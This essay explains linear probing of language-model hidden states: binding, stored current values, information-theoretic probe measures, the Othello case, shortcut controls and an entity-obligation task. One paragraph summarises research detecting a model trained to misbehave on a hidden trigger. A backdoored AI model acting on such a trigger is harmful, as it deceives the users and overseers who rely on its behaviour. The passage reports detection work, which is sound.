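# Probing Hidden States for Active Mappings, Recency and Corrected Values: What Linear Probes Can and Cannot Show About Stored State

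## What it means for a model to store a current value

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal activations, leaving the network itself unchanged, to test whether those activations alone are enough to predict some property of the input. With language models, one such property is the current value of something that changes during a text, such as a booking that a customer moves or a variable that a program reassigns. The model should answer with the current value, but sometimes it answers with an earlier one. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested two commercial models on the state resulting from warehouse and software-release logs of 2,048 operations. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 correctly, and nine more of its responses hit the length limit. Both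 answered all 40 correctly when given the final state instead of the history. Probes are one way to try to tell whether a model that fails in this way has lost the current value or still has it but doesn't use it.

Take a short text about lockers:

> Ana has locker 14. Ben has locker 52. Cleo has locker 37. Dev has locker 68. Correction: Ben now has locker 91. Correction: Dev now has locker 25. What is Ben's locker number now?

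The answer is 91. A reader who used the first number given for Ben would answer 52, and one who used the last number on the page would answer 25, which is Dev's.

Each statement creates a *binding*, the association of one item with one value. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) study a similar case in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, and the model has to associate Alice with Paris and Bob with Bangkok. They point out that these bindings must be stored in the model's activations. The weights were fixed during training, so they may hold the fact that Paris is the capital of France, but they hold nothing about where this Alice lives or about Ben's locker.

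The *active mapping* is the set of bindings in force at a given point in the text. After the fourth sentence, it is Ana 14, Ben 52, Cleo 37, Dev 68. When the question comes, it is Ana 14, Ben 91, Cleo 37, Dev 25. A mapping can also be a rule. For example, if a notice adds 100 to everyone's number, all four values change, but the new values don't appear in the text.

For Ben, 91 is the *current value* and 52 is an *old value*. The current value comes from the latest valid assignment, which need not be the latest mention. If the text went on to say that Ben's former locker, 52, had a dent, 52 would be the last number connected with Ben, but his current value would still be 91. In one dialogue that Guo and colleagues built, a user switches from visual learning to reading and later remarks that visual was an earlier choice and is no longer current. Asked for the latest preference, the open-weight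 model Qwen2.5-7B answered "visual."

A *recency signal* is information in the activations about which of several items came later. It could help a model select 91 over 52, but only if it indicates which of Ben's two assignments came later. A signal that marks the latest number in the whole text would indicate Dev's number instead.

### How a transformer processes the text

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We assume here that each locker number is one token, though some models split numbers into digits. The transformer turns each token into a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one token and one layer is a *hidden state*, also called an activation. It has hundreds of components in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one.

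Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, popularized a helpful way of seeing this. Every token has a running vector, its *residual stream*, and each layer reads from that vector and adds something to it. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, slightly simplified, the hidden state at position *i* after layer *l* is

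h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + A(i, l) + F(i, l)

where A is the contribution of attention and F that of a feedforward block, which works on one position at a time. Since layers add, whatever one of them writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deliberately cancels it by writing the negative.

Attention is the only part that moves information between positions. An attention head at position *i* computes a match score with every position *j* up to and including *i*, converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream at *i*. If a head working at the final question mark puts most of its weight on the token "91," it copies information about 91 to the question mark. (The vectors that do the matching are called queries and keys, and the vectors that carry the content are called values. Those "values" have nothing to do with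 the value of Ben's locker.)

After the final layer, the model multiplies the last token's vector by a matrix that yields one score, a *logit*, for each token in its vocabulary. The answer is usually the token with the highest score. The last token of the question is therefore the *query position*, where the model is about to answer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes that the final input position is also the only one with access to the whole input.

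The model computes the hidden states at "52" only from the words up to "52", so they would be the same without the two corrections and the question. A correction adds a second statement, but it cannot change the hidden states at the first to mark the number as obsolete. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) makes this point about task-oriented dialogue, such as hotel booking, and supports it with measurements. Across 304 events in which a user changed a value, and in eight models, probes identified the old value at its original mention 86.8 to 89.8 percent of the time and the new value at its own mention 88.5 to 94.1 percent of the time. Guessing between the two would be right 50 percent of the time.

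Newer hybrid models complicate this because they replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which needs less computation. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear, Nemotron-H and Granite-4.0-H as examples. An ordinary attention layer keeps a separate entry for every earlier token, whereas a linear-attention layer keeps a single fixed-size summary and updates it in place (*Just Let Linear States Forget the Distant Past*, 2026).

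An old value can disappear from that summary. Several of these layers follow the delta rule, which *KDA+* (2026) sets out. The layer's state is a matrix S, and presenting a key vector k retrieves the content Sᵀk. To write new content v under the same key, the layer retrieves the existing content and adds only the difference, v − Sᵀk. If k has length one and the layer writes at full strength, the next retrieval returns Sᵀk + (v − Sᵀk), which equals v, so the old content is gone. In the locker example, this would require the layer to produce nearly the same key for Ben at both mentions.

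Still, the attention layers that remain in a hybrid seem to do the exact lookups. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) let two hybrids process a text, then discarded either the attention entries or the fixed-size summary before asking a question. The models kept 64 to 98 percent of their normal accuracy at retrieving listed items when only the attention entries remained, but retrieved none when only the summary remained. Because wiping a memory puts a model in an unnatural state, the researchers also combined the attention entries from one text with the summary from another. In at least 99 percent of cases, the facts in the answer came from the first text and its language came from the second.

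### Three things "stored" can mean

The claim that a model stores Ben's current locker number could mean (a) that the model can look up the relevant statements in its earlier activations, (b) that one vector holds an up-to-date summary of everybody's number, or (c) that the model works out Ben's number only when asked for it. These three possibilities predict different probe results, depending on where in the text researchers apply the probe and whose number they try to read.

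The lookup sense is the weakest. A probe on the hidden state at "91" should recover 91, and one at "52" should recover 52, because the number is the token itself. The probe may also recover the owner, because attention can carry "Ben" forward a few words. It cannot recover at "52" that Ben has since moved. The architecture of an ordinary transformer provides this kind of storage almost automatically, so to claim that a model has it is to claim little more than that the model has been given the text.

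The claim that a model keeps a running summary is far stronger. The natural place to test it is the hidden state at the period just before the question, which the question can't have influenced. Four probes applied there, one per person, should return 14, 91, 37 and 25. Applied two sentences earlier, after "Dev has locker 68," the same probes should return 14, 52, 37 and 68. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, designed a similar test for texts about seven boxes whose contents change. They trained 100 "global" probes, one for each object that might appear, to predict which box the object was in, if any. They used the hidden state at the end of the prompt, where a true summary should cover all seven boxes even though the prompt asks about only one.

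The layer at which a probe can read a summary depends on how the model builds it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) works this out for sequences of reshuffles, in which each new arrangement depends on the one before. If a model applied one reshuffle per layer, a probe at layer *l* could get the right arrangement for about *l* out of *T* points in a sequence of length *T*. If it merged neighboring reshuffles in pairs, then merged the pairs, its reach would double with each layer and the fraction would grow as 2ˡ/T. The locker corrections are easier than reshuffles because "Ben now has locker 91" replaces the old number without depending on it. The result of "Ben and Dev swap lockers" does depend on the old numbers, so a model could keep an accurate summary through any number of corrections and lose it after a few swaps.

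If the model assembles the answer only when asked, the probe at the period before the question should fail for everyone, including Ben. At the query position, from some layer onward, it should recover Ben's number but not Cleo's. Tang and colleagues tested for this with "local" probes, which judged only whether an object was in the box the prompt asked about. Their results favored this account over the running summary.

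Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, describes how a model might assemble the answer. When the model is given a list of facts and a question about one of them, the last token's hidden state first comes to indicate that fact's position in the list, and later layers retrieve the fact's content. Zhou measured the average change in the hidden state when a question switches from one fact to another, then added that change to the hidden state in a new list of four facts with different names. Qwen2.5-7B answered with the fact the change indicated in 84.1 percent of cases, Gemma-3-4B in 53.9 percent and Llama-3.1-8B in 36.2 percent. Random changes of equal size almost never had this effect. If this account is right, a probe for "91" at a middle layer might fail even though a probe for "fifth statement" succeeds.

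Each name in Zhou's lists has only one fact, so the name in the question determines which fact to read. Ben, however, has two facts, in the second and fifth statements, and the model must use the fifth. Dokme and Heck describe the process as append, select and deploy. Statements accumulate, the model has to select the one that applies, and the result then has to reach the output. An answer of 52 could come from a failure to select or to deploy.

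| What researchers try to read, and where | (a) Lookup only | (b) Running summary | (c) Assembled when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The number 52, at the token "52" | Recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable |
| Ben's current number, at the period before the question | Not recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| Ben's current number, at the query position | Not recoverable | Recoverable | Recoverable from some layer on |
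| Cleo's number, at the query position of Ben's question | Not recoverable | Recoverable | Not recoverable |

The experiment in the third row, though the obvious one to run, does not distinguish a model that keeps a running summary from one that assembles the answer on demand. At the last layer, its result is close to uninformative. The logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, apart from a rescaling step, so whenever the model answers 91, some linear readout of that state yields 91. Probing for the values of people who were not asked about, or at positions before the question, does distinguish the two accounts. Real models may also fall between them, for instance by keeping a summary of only the last two or three changes.

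### Recoverable, for the right reason, and used

A value is *recoverable* if a probe can predict it from hidden states it was not trained on. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the ways scientists talk about representation into three levels: a state may carry information, it may carry it in a form that something else could use, or something may actually use it. They put linear decoding at the middle level because a linear decoder is a proxy for what a later stage could extract with little further processing. Information can be present without being linearly decodable. For example, the signals leaving the retina contain the identity of the object in view, but the brain has to process them much further before a linear decoder could recover it. A probe's success is therefore good evidence that information is present, but its failure is poor evidence that the information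 is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a thousand locker texts in which the last sentence always corrects the person the question asks about. A probe that picks up the latest number in the text will score perfectly, but on Ben's text it will return 25. The researcher has mistaken a recency signal for a stored record of who has which locker. A high overall score therefore doesn't show that the probe recovers the value for the right reason. *Representation in large language models* cites Levinstein and Herrmann for the general worry that one can seldom know whether a probe tracks the feature of interest or another that was correlated with it in the training data. Baker and colleagues rule out spurious dependence even at their most permissive level. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), Yonatan Belinkov's survey of the method, lists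 several conclusions that researchers have drawn from good scores, about the quality of a representation or how easily information can be extracted from it, and warns that it is less obvious what such scores actually show.

Even when a probe decodes the right value, the model may not use it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports an example from image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the parts of the image that showed the objects, yet replacing those activations had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but replacing the activations changed the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a parallel in human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from many brain regions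 but only some of those signals predict how people categorize it.

The usual remedy is an *intervention*, a deliberate change to the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. The choice of intervention matters. In Qwen3.5-9B, Zeng and colleagues studied a group of layers just before the one that looks up the answer in a small dictionary. When they disabled the group, accuracy stayed at 100 percent because later layers made up for the loss. When they replaced the group's output at the query position with the output from a prompt about a different entry, the model answered with that entry 99 percent of the time. The first experiment alone might have led them to conclude that the model did not need those layers.

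Even a successful intervention shows only that changing a component changes the model's behavior, not what the component does. Hu and colleagues call the first causal relevance and the second causal role. If a researcher alters the hidden state at the end of Ben's question and the model's answer switches from 91 to 52, the altered part may have held the locker number, a pointer to the fifth statement, or the recency signal that favored that statement over the second.

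## How a linear probe works and what its score measures

To test whether the current locker number is recoverable at the query position, a researcher writes several thousand texts like Ben's, varying the names, the numbers, the order of the statements and the person in the question. To keep the example small, suppose the answer is one of eight equally common numbers. The researcher runs the model on each text, saves the hidden state at the final question mark after, for example, layer 20, and labels it with the right answer. This gives a vector h with *d* components and a label Z for each text.

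The probe turns h into eight probabilities:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

W is a matrix with one row per locker number, and b holds one offset per number. The score for a number is the dot product of h with that number's row, plus the offset, so each row is a direction in the space of hidden states. Softmax exponentiates the eight scores and divides each exponential by the sum of all eight, so the results are positive and add up to one. If h has 4,096 components, the probe has 32,776 adjustable parameters.

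Fitting the probe means choosing W and b to minimize the average *cross-entropy*, −log₂ p(Z), over the training texts. This loss is zero when the probe gives the right number a probability of 1, one bit when it gives ½, and three bits when it gives ⅛. The problem is convex, so it has no poor local minima. Researchers usually add regularization, such as a penalty on the squared size of W, to discourage overfitting. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, also tried limiting the rank of W. A linear probe for 45 parts of speech scored 97.2 percent without the limit and 97.0 percent when W had rank 10, which restricts the probe to ten directions in the hidden state.

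The researcher uses a second set of texts to choose the layer and the penalty strength, then scores the probe on a third set not used for either choice.

*Probing Classifiers* traces the method to 2015 work on word vectors. Alain and Bengio (2016) applied it to image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, comparing their probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In one network, probe error fell almost steadily from 99 percent at the input to 31 percent after the last block. According to *LPASS* (2025), researchers typically fit a probe after every layer of a language model.

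In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend probes mainly for generating hypotheses that interventions can then test. They also consider probes useful for detection, where it matters less whether the model relies on the information. In their example, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied a model trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. They averaged the model's hidden states separately for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous, and took the difference between the averages as a direction. An input with the trigger scored higher along this direction than one without it more than 99 percent of the time, although the examples used to compute the direction contained no trigger.

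### From loss to bits

Accuracy counts only whether the top-ranked number is right. The held-out loss also reflects how much probability the probe gave that number, and it converts into a measure of information. The entropy H(Z) is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone looks at the hidden state, here log₂ 8 = 3 bits. H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterward, and the difference between them is the *mutual information*, I(Z; h). Nobody can compute H(Z | h) directly, because it depends on the true probability of each answer given each vector. But Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show how a probe's loss bounds it. If p is the true distribution and q the probe's, then

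CE = E[−log₂ q(Z | h)] = H(Z | h) + E[KL(p ‖ q)]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, so the loss is at least H(Z | h), and therefore

I(Z; h) ≥ H(Z) − CE

A held-out loss of 1.2 bits would mean that the hidden state contains at least 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 bits of information about the answer. The remaining uncertainty is the same as in an even choice among about 2.3 numbers instead of eight. Most software uses natural logarithms and would report this loss as 0.83. The bound holds for the expected loss on new texts, which a finite test set only estimates.

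Bits from any source count toward the total. If only four of the eight numbers appear in each text, a probe that detects which four and gives each a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. It has recovered one bit without any information about who has which locker.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to parts of speech in eleven languages, using vectors from BERT, an early language model. For English, the entropy was 3.61 bits and the loss 0.23, so the vectors contained at least 3.38 bits of information about part of speech. Fixed word vectors, which ignore the rest of the sentence, had a loss of 0.39, so context seemed to add 0.16 bits. In Turkish, however, the fixed vectors had the lower loss, 0.23 against BERT's 0.36. BERT's vectors can't actually contain less information than the fixed ones, because a BERT vector in principle determines the word, and therefore its fixed vector.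 The bound for BERT was just looser. The difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, so a small gap between two layers or two models may reflect differences in the probes more than differences in information.

### The prompt already contains the answer

A more basic objection applies to reading the score as a measure of what a hidden state contains. The model computes a hidden state h from the prompt alone, so h cannot carry more information about the answer Z than the prompt does. This is the *data-processing inequality*: I(Z; h) ≤ I(Z; prompt). Pimentel and colleagues argue further that two different prompts almost never produce exactly the same vector, so one could in principle recover the prompt from the vector. In that case, h carries exactly as much information about Z as the prompt does.

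The text about Ben determines his locker number, so all three bits of the number are present at the query position in every layer that has received information from the whole text, even in a network with random weights. A powerful enough probe could reconstruct the text and look up the number itself. The same is true at the period before the question, because all the words that determine Ben's number have already appeared. A linear probe can therefore fail there even though the number is present.

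Alain and Bengio also noticed that their probes did better in deeper layers, even though no layer can have more information about the label than the layer before it. To illustrate this, they compared a photograph of a lion with a printout of an image file's raw bytes. The printout contains more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognize the lion in time to run.

A probe therefore measures how easy the information is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues argued that researchers estimating mutual information should use the strongest probe available, because it gives the tightest bound. But they conceded that researchers would learn about language from a perfect probe and nothing about the model, and they urged the field to define ease of extraction rigorously. Two proposals from the same year offer such definitions.

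Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, start by fixing a family V of allowed predictors. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest expected loss that any member of the family can achieve:

H_V(Z | h) = min over f in V of E[−log₂ f(Z | h)]

The *V-information* is the amount by which access to h lowers the best achievable loss, H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | h). If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, the 1.8 bits in the locker example are an estimate of how much information a linear readout can use. Processing can increase V-information, so it does not obey the data-processing inequality. For example, an encrypted message contains as much information as the plain text, but a reader without the key can use almost none of it. Decrypting the message creates usable information,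 and a layer of a network can do the same.

The measure can also be computed for a single example, and *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that this pointwise version can be negative. If the probe gives Ben's correct number a probability of only 0.05, its loss on that text is 4.3 bits, which is 1.3 bits more than the loss from ignoring the hidden state.

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures effort instead. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. In the paper's *online code*, she sends a small first batch without compression. Both then train the same probe on that batch, and she uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until she has sent all the labels. The total number of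 bits is small if the probe predicts well after few examples.

With eight locker numbers and 1,000 texts, sending the labels uncompressed takes 3,000 bits. If a probe does no better than guessing on the first 100 texts and then has a loss of 0.2 bits per text, the total is 300 + 180 = 480 bits. If another probe takes 500 texts to reach the same loss, its total is 1,500 + 100 = 1,600 bits, although both probes would get the same score on a test at the end.

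Voita and Titov found gaps of this kind in practice. They used a nonlinear probe on an early language model, ELMo, to compare real parts of speech with arbitrary tags that the probe could only memorize. In one layer, the accuracies were fairly close, at 97.5 percent for the real tags and 91.9 percent for the arbitrary ones, but the code lengths were 96,000 and 515,000 bits. In the lowest layer, accuracy was higher on the arbitrary tags, but the code length was still shorter for the real ones. A second method, which includes the description of the probe's weights in the code length, gave similar results. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

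V-information is closer to measuring what a later layer could extract from the hidden state, since training has already fixed that layer's weights. Description length is better for detecting when a probe needed a large number of training examples to reach its score.

### More dimensions than examples

With too few examples, a probe's accuracy on its own training set is worthless. Take *n* hidden states with *d* components each, and give each one a label of +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. A linear probe that reproduces these labels exactly has to satisfy

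w · hᵢ + b = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n

These are *n* linear equations in *d* + 1 unknowns, the components of w and the offset b. If the points are in general position (no accidental alignments) and *n* is at most *d* + 1, the equations have a solution whatever the labels are. With 4,096 components, a probe can perfectly fit labels chosen by coin toss on up to 4,097 texts. Even with twice as many texts, half of all possible labelings are linearly separable. The same result holds for eight locker numbers, because the researcher can solve one such system per number.

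On new texts, the coin-toss probe would be right half the time, so held-out scoring reveals the problem. But a probe trained on too little data may still miss information that is there. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) reports that when labeled examples are very scarce, a learner can do worse with BERT's long vectors than with no vector at all. Alain and Bengio suggested using only a random subset of the components when there are too many.

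### What a linear probe misses

In a plane, where *d* is 2, a straight line can separate three points that don't lie on one line under any labeling, but it can't separate some labelings of four points. For example, suppose Ana and Ben have lockers 14 and 91, and the hidden state has two components. One, *s*, is +1 if Ana has 14 and −1 if she has 91. The other, *q*, is +1 if the question is about Ana and −1 if it is about Ben. The answer is 14 when *s* and *q* match and 91 when they differ, so it depends on the product *sq*. Computer scientists call this pattern XOR, for "exclusive or."

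A linear probe for the answer would need weights u and v and an offset c such that us + vq + c is positive for 14 and negative for 91. The two cases with answer 14 require

u + v + c > 0 and −u − v + c > 0

and adding them gives c > 0. The two cases with answer 91 require

u − v + c < 0 and −u + v + c < 0

which give c < 0. No such probe exists. If the four cases are equally common, the fitted probe has weights of zero and a loss of exactly one bit, the same as guessing. Yet linear probes for *s* and *q* would both be perfect, and if a later layer added the product *sq* as a third component, a linear probe for the answer would be perfect too.

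This is a plausible state for a model that has encoded both the assignments and the question but has not yet combined them. A probe with its own hidden layer could recover the answer, but it might do so by computing the product itself. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) offers a way to separate the probe's contribution from the model's. Jin and Rinard took a model trained on programs that move a robot around a grid and probed it for the robot's intermediate states. They compared the probe's accuracy on the true states with its accuracy on the states that would follow if the commands had other meanings. If the alternative states are at least as easy for a probe to learn, any higher accuracy on the true states must come from the model.

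### The Othello case

In Othello, two players place black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares, and a move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on 20 million random games, written only as lists of moves, and it learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01 percent. They then trained probes to predict from its hidden states whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes had error rates of at least 20 percent, while the best probe with one hidden layer had an error rate of 1.7 percent. On a network with random weights, the same nonlinear probes had error rates above 25 percent, so the probes weren't simply working out the board from the moves. The researchers concluded that if the model represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

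Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, noticed that some neurons responded on every other move. The model predicts moves for both players, so what matters for the next move is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Nanda therefore suspected that the model tracked "mine" and "yours" rather than black and white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, tested the idea systematically:

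| Probe and labels | Best accuracy in any layer |
|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The two linear probes had the same form and worked on the same model, but their labels differed. The XOR pattern explains why their scores differed too. Let *m* be +1 for a disc of the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let *t* be +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's. A disc is black exactly when *mt* is +1. Nanda speculated that the nonlinear probe had extracted both features and combined them. Consistent with this, a linear probe trained only on Black's turns or only on White's was nearly perfect, since *t* is then constant. About 53 percent of squares are empty, so a probe that identified all of those and guessed the color of the rest would score about 76 percent, close to the 75 percent observed.

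Nanda and colleagues also added the probe's directions to the model's activations to change the owner of a disc. The model's predictions then averaged 0.10 errors relative to the legal moves on the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the intervention. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), a linear probe could read the board from a one-layer Othello model, but interventions indicated that the model didn't use this information to choose moves.

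### What a failed probe shows

If a probe for Ben's locker number has a held-out loss of 3 bits, the lower bound on mutual information is zero, which is compatible with any amount of information. The same result is much stronger evidence about linearly usable information, because fitting finds the best linear probe for the training data, and Xu and colleagues prove that the error of the estimate shrinks as the data grow, typically halving when the number of examples quadruples. With enough texts and a mild penalty, a failure shows that no linear readout of that layer and position predicts those labels well on texts of that kind. The model may still have the information in another form, as the Othello probes for black and white illustrate.

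A probe's failure is more informative if another probe, trained on the same hidden states and the same number of texts, recovers something simpler, such as the name in the question. If accuracy is still rising as the training set grows, the probe may need more data. A researcher can also try other labels, such as the position of the statement that gives Ben's current number, as Zhou's results suggest. If the model goes on to answer 91, a failure at layer 20 helps locate a step in the computation, because the number must become linearly readable somewhere between that layer and the output.

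## Shortcuts a probe can take and the controls that expose them

A linear probe that returns the right locker number on half of all new texts may have recovered the active mapping, or it may have picked up a simpler cue that often coincides with the right answer. It may detect only *which values are present* and guess among them, or return *the last value mentioned*. If corrections take the form "Ben now has locker 91, not 52," old numbers appear twice and current ones once, so the probe can use *mention counts*. If every text introduces Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev in that order and corrects them in the same order, the sixth number is always Ben's current one, so the probe can use *position in the text*.

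Two more shortcuts come from how the researcher builds the dataset. The first is *label frequency*. If 25 is the answer to 15 percent of the questions, a probe that always returns 25 will be right 15 percent of the time. The second is *memorized item identity*. If Ben ends up with locker 91 in most of the training texts, a probe can detect "Ben" in the question and return 91 without any information from the statements.

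At the query position, a probe can also read the answer the model is about to give, since the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state. If the model answers 90 percent of the questions correctly, a probe on that state can score about 90 percent by reading that answer, and the researcher learns no more than they would from the model's output.

Applying a probe at the wrong token can also create a shortcut. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) describes probes on vision-language models that predicted the color of "node A" in a diagram. On image patches that contained colored nodes, the probes reached 100 percent accuracy by reporting the patch's own color, without determining whether the patch showed node A. Similarly, a probe for Ben's number would report 91 at the token "91" without determining whether that number was Ben's. The researchers added diagrams without a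 node A and labeled them "not applicable," so that a probe could no longer succeed just by reporting the patch's color.

### One design in numbers

Suppose every text has four people. Each of them gets a number and later changes it once, the eight numbers are all different, and they come from a pool of 20. The question is equally likely to be about any of the four. The probe's expected score then depends on what it recovers:

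| What the probe recovers | Accuracy | Accuracy when the question is about the last person corrected | Share of errors that are the person's old number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.05 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Which eight numbers are in the text | 0.125 | 0.125 | 14% |
| Which four numbers are current, but not whose they are | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| The last number mentioned | 0.25 | 1 | 0% |
| The person's two numbers, but not which is current | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
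| The person's current number | 1 | 1 | No errors |

Guessing evenly among the eight numbers in the text gives the *present-set baseline* of 0.125. A probe that reaches this baseline does two and a half times as well as a guess from the pool, but only because the hidden state contains information about which numbers occurred. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) probed four code models for the final value of a variable in real Python programs, and the result depended on the choice of baseline. On three of the models, the probe scored 2.8 to 3.7 times the chance level of 0.10 for the full set of possible values. But none of the four probes clearly beat the present-set baseline of about 0.31.

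A probe that identifies the current numbers but not who has each one would score 0.25, and so would a probe that always returns the last number in the text. The researcher can tell them apart by separately scoring the questions about the person whose number was corrected last, because the second probe gets all of those right and all the others wrong.

An accuracy of 0.5 is also ambiguous. The probe may always narrow the answer down to Ben's two numbers and then guess between them. Or it may recover the current number in 43 percent of texts and guess among all eight numbers in the rest, since 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.125 is also 0.5. Every error is Ben's old number in the first case, compared with only one error in seven in the second.

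An accuracy reliably above 0.5 requires some information about which of the person's two numbers is current, but a cue as crude as position in the text can provide it. If all the first assignments come before all the corrections, the current numbers are always the last four. A linear probe can then give one point to each number associated with the person in the question and one point to each number in the second half of the text. Ben's current number, 91, gets two points, while his old number, 52, and everyone else's current numbers get one each. The probe scores 1.0, but it would fail on a text that corrected Ben before introducing Cleo and Dev.

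To prevent this, a researcher can mix corrections with first assignments, leave some numbers unchanged, change others twice and mention old numbers again. This changes the expected scores. In the original text about Ben, only two of the four numbers change, so the present-set baseline is 1/6. A probe that identifies a person's numbers but doesn't distinguish the current one would score 0.75, because two of the four people have only one number.

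Small test sets make these distinctions hard to detect. With 200 test texts, an accuracy of 0.25 has a standard error of 0.03, so a score of 0.29 would not show that the probe had recovered more than the last number mentioned.

When the wording is too varied for such calculations, researchers can train a classifier on the text itself and measure its accuracy. With the locker texts, a linear classifier given only which words occur should reach about 0.125. One that uses short sequences of words can learn that a number after "now has locker" is current, and reach 0.25. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tested probes that predict which capabilities a request requires, using 220 requests with deliberately misleading wording. The probes on Llama 3.1 8B got the targeted requirement right 79 percent of the time, compared with about 62 percent for three classifiers given only the text. For this comparison,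 *Excess Separability* (2026) calls for the strongest classifier that anyone can build from the surface differences.

### The entity-obligation task

*Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) uses a task that removes several shortcuts by design. Each trial pairs eight nouns (entities) with eight action words (obligations) and lists the pairs in the form "entity: obligation." The list is followed by 64 tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary. The prompt then ends with "The task for X is:", where X is one of the eight entities. The model answers correctly if it gives the obligation paired with X the highest logit among all possible obligations.

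The researchers drew the nouns from a list of 47 and the obligations from a list of 25, with new pairs in every trial, so a probe could not predict an obligation by memorizing which noun it went with. A random guess among all 25 obligations would be right 4 percent of the time, and a guess among the eight present in the trial would be right 12.5 percent of the time (the present-set baseline). The probe had to choose among all 25, but the researchers compared its accuracy with the higher baseline, which makes their margins conservative.

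They ran 16 open models, with 410 million to 14 billion parameters, on 600 trials for each of three random seeds. They trained a probe at every layer on the first 200 trials and chose the layer with the highest accuracy on the next 200. They then refitted the probe at that layer on all 400 trials and tested it on the last 200.

The separate set for choosing the layer prevents *layer-selection leakage*. Suppose a model has 30 layers and the probe's true accuracy is 0.125 at all of them. Measured on 200 trials, the scores would scatter around 0.125 with a standard error of 0.023. If the layers were independent, the highest score would average about 0.17, and a researcher who reported it would seem to have found a signal. Neighboring layers are similar, so the real inflation is smaller. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026)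 gives an example of this inflation with AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. With shuffled labels, the average over all layers was 0.488, close to the chance level of 0.5, but the best layers averaged between 0.539 and 0.578, depending on the style of writing, and one reached 0.622.

Ravulapalli and Chadha left one of their plots out of their evidence because they had used test accuracy to pick its layer. In *Legible Failures*, the chosen layer differed between seeds in 10 of the 16 models, so a single run is not enough to support a claim that a model holds its bindings at one particular layer.

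### Changing only the question

A probe can still use presence or recency even with fresh pairs. Ravulapalli and colleagues tested for both with a *query-entity counterfactual*. They kept the list of pairs the same, asked about each of the eight nouns in turn, and checked whether the probe's answer changed to match. A probe that responds only to the list gives the same answer all eight times, so it can be right at most once, for a score of 1/8.

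Accuracy averaged about 0.50 across the 16 models. The margin over the baseline was 0.371, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.243 to 0.503. Fifteen models scored above 0.125. Scores ranged from 0.109 for Pythia-410M to 0.978 for Qwen2.5-14B, and some of the 15, such as Qwen2.5-0.5B at 0.159, were only slightly better than guessing. A second implementation, which shared no analysis code with the first, used lists of four pairs. On the four models tested, the probe switched to the new noun's obligation in 73 to 87 percent of cases and stayed with the original noun's in 10 to 13 percent.

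A probe that decodes the model's upcoming answer would also pass this test, because the answer changes with the question. This could fully explain the result for Qwen2.5-14B, which answered 97.9 percent of the trials correctly. But Pythia-1.4B answered only 25.9 percent correctly, while its probe followed the question 71.4 percent of the time, so decoding the upcoming answer can't fully explain that result. Across models, the probes also beat the present-set baseline on trials that the model got wrong.

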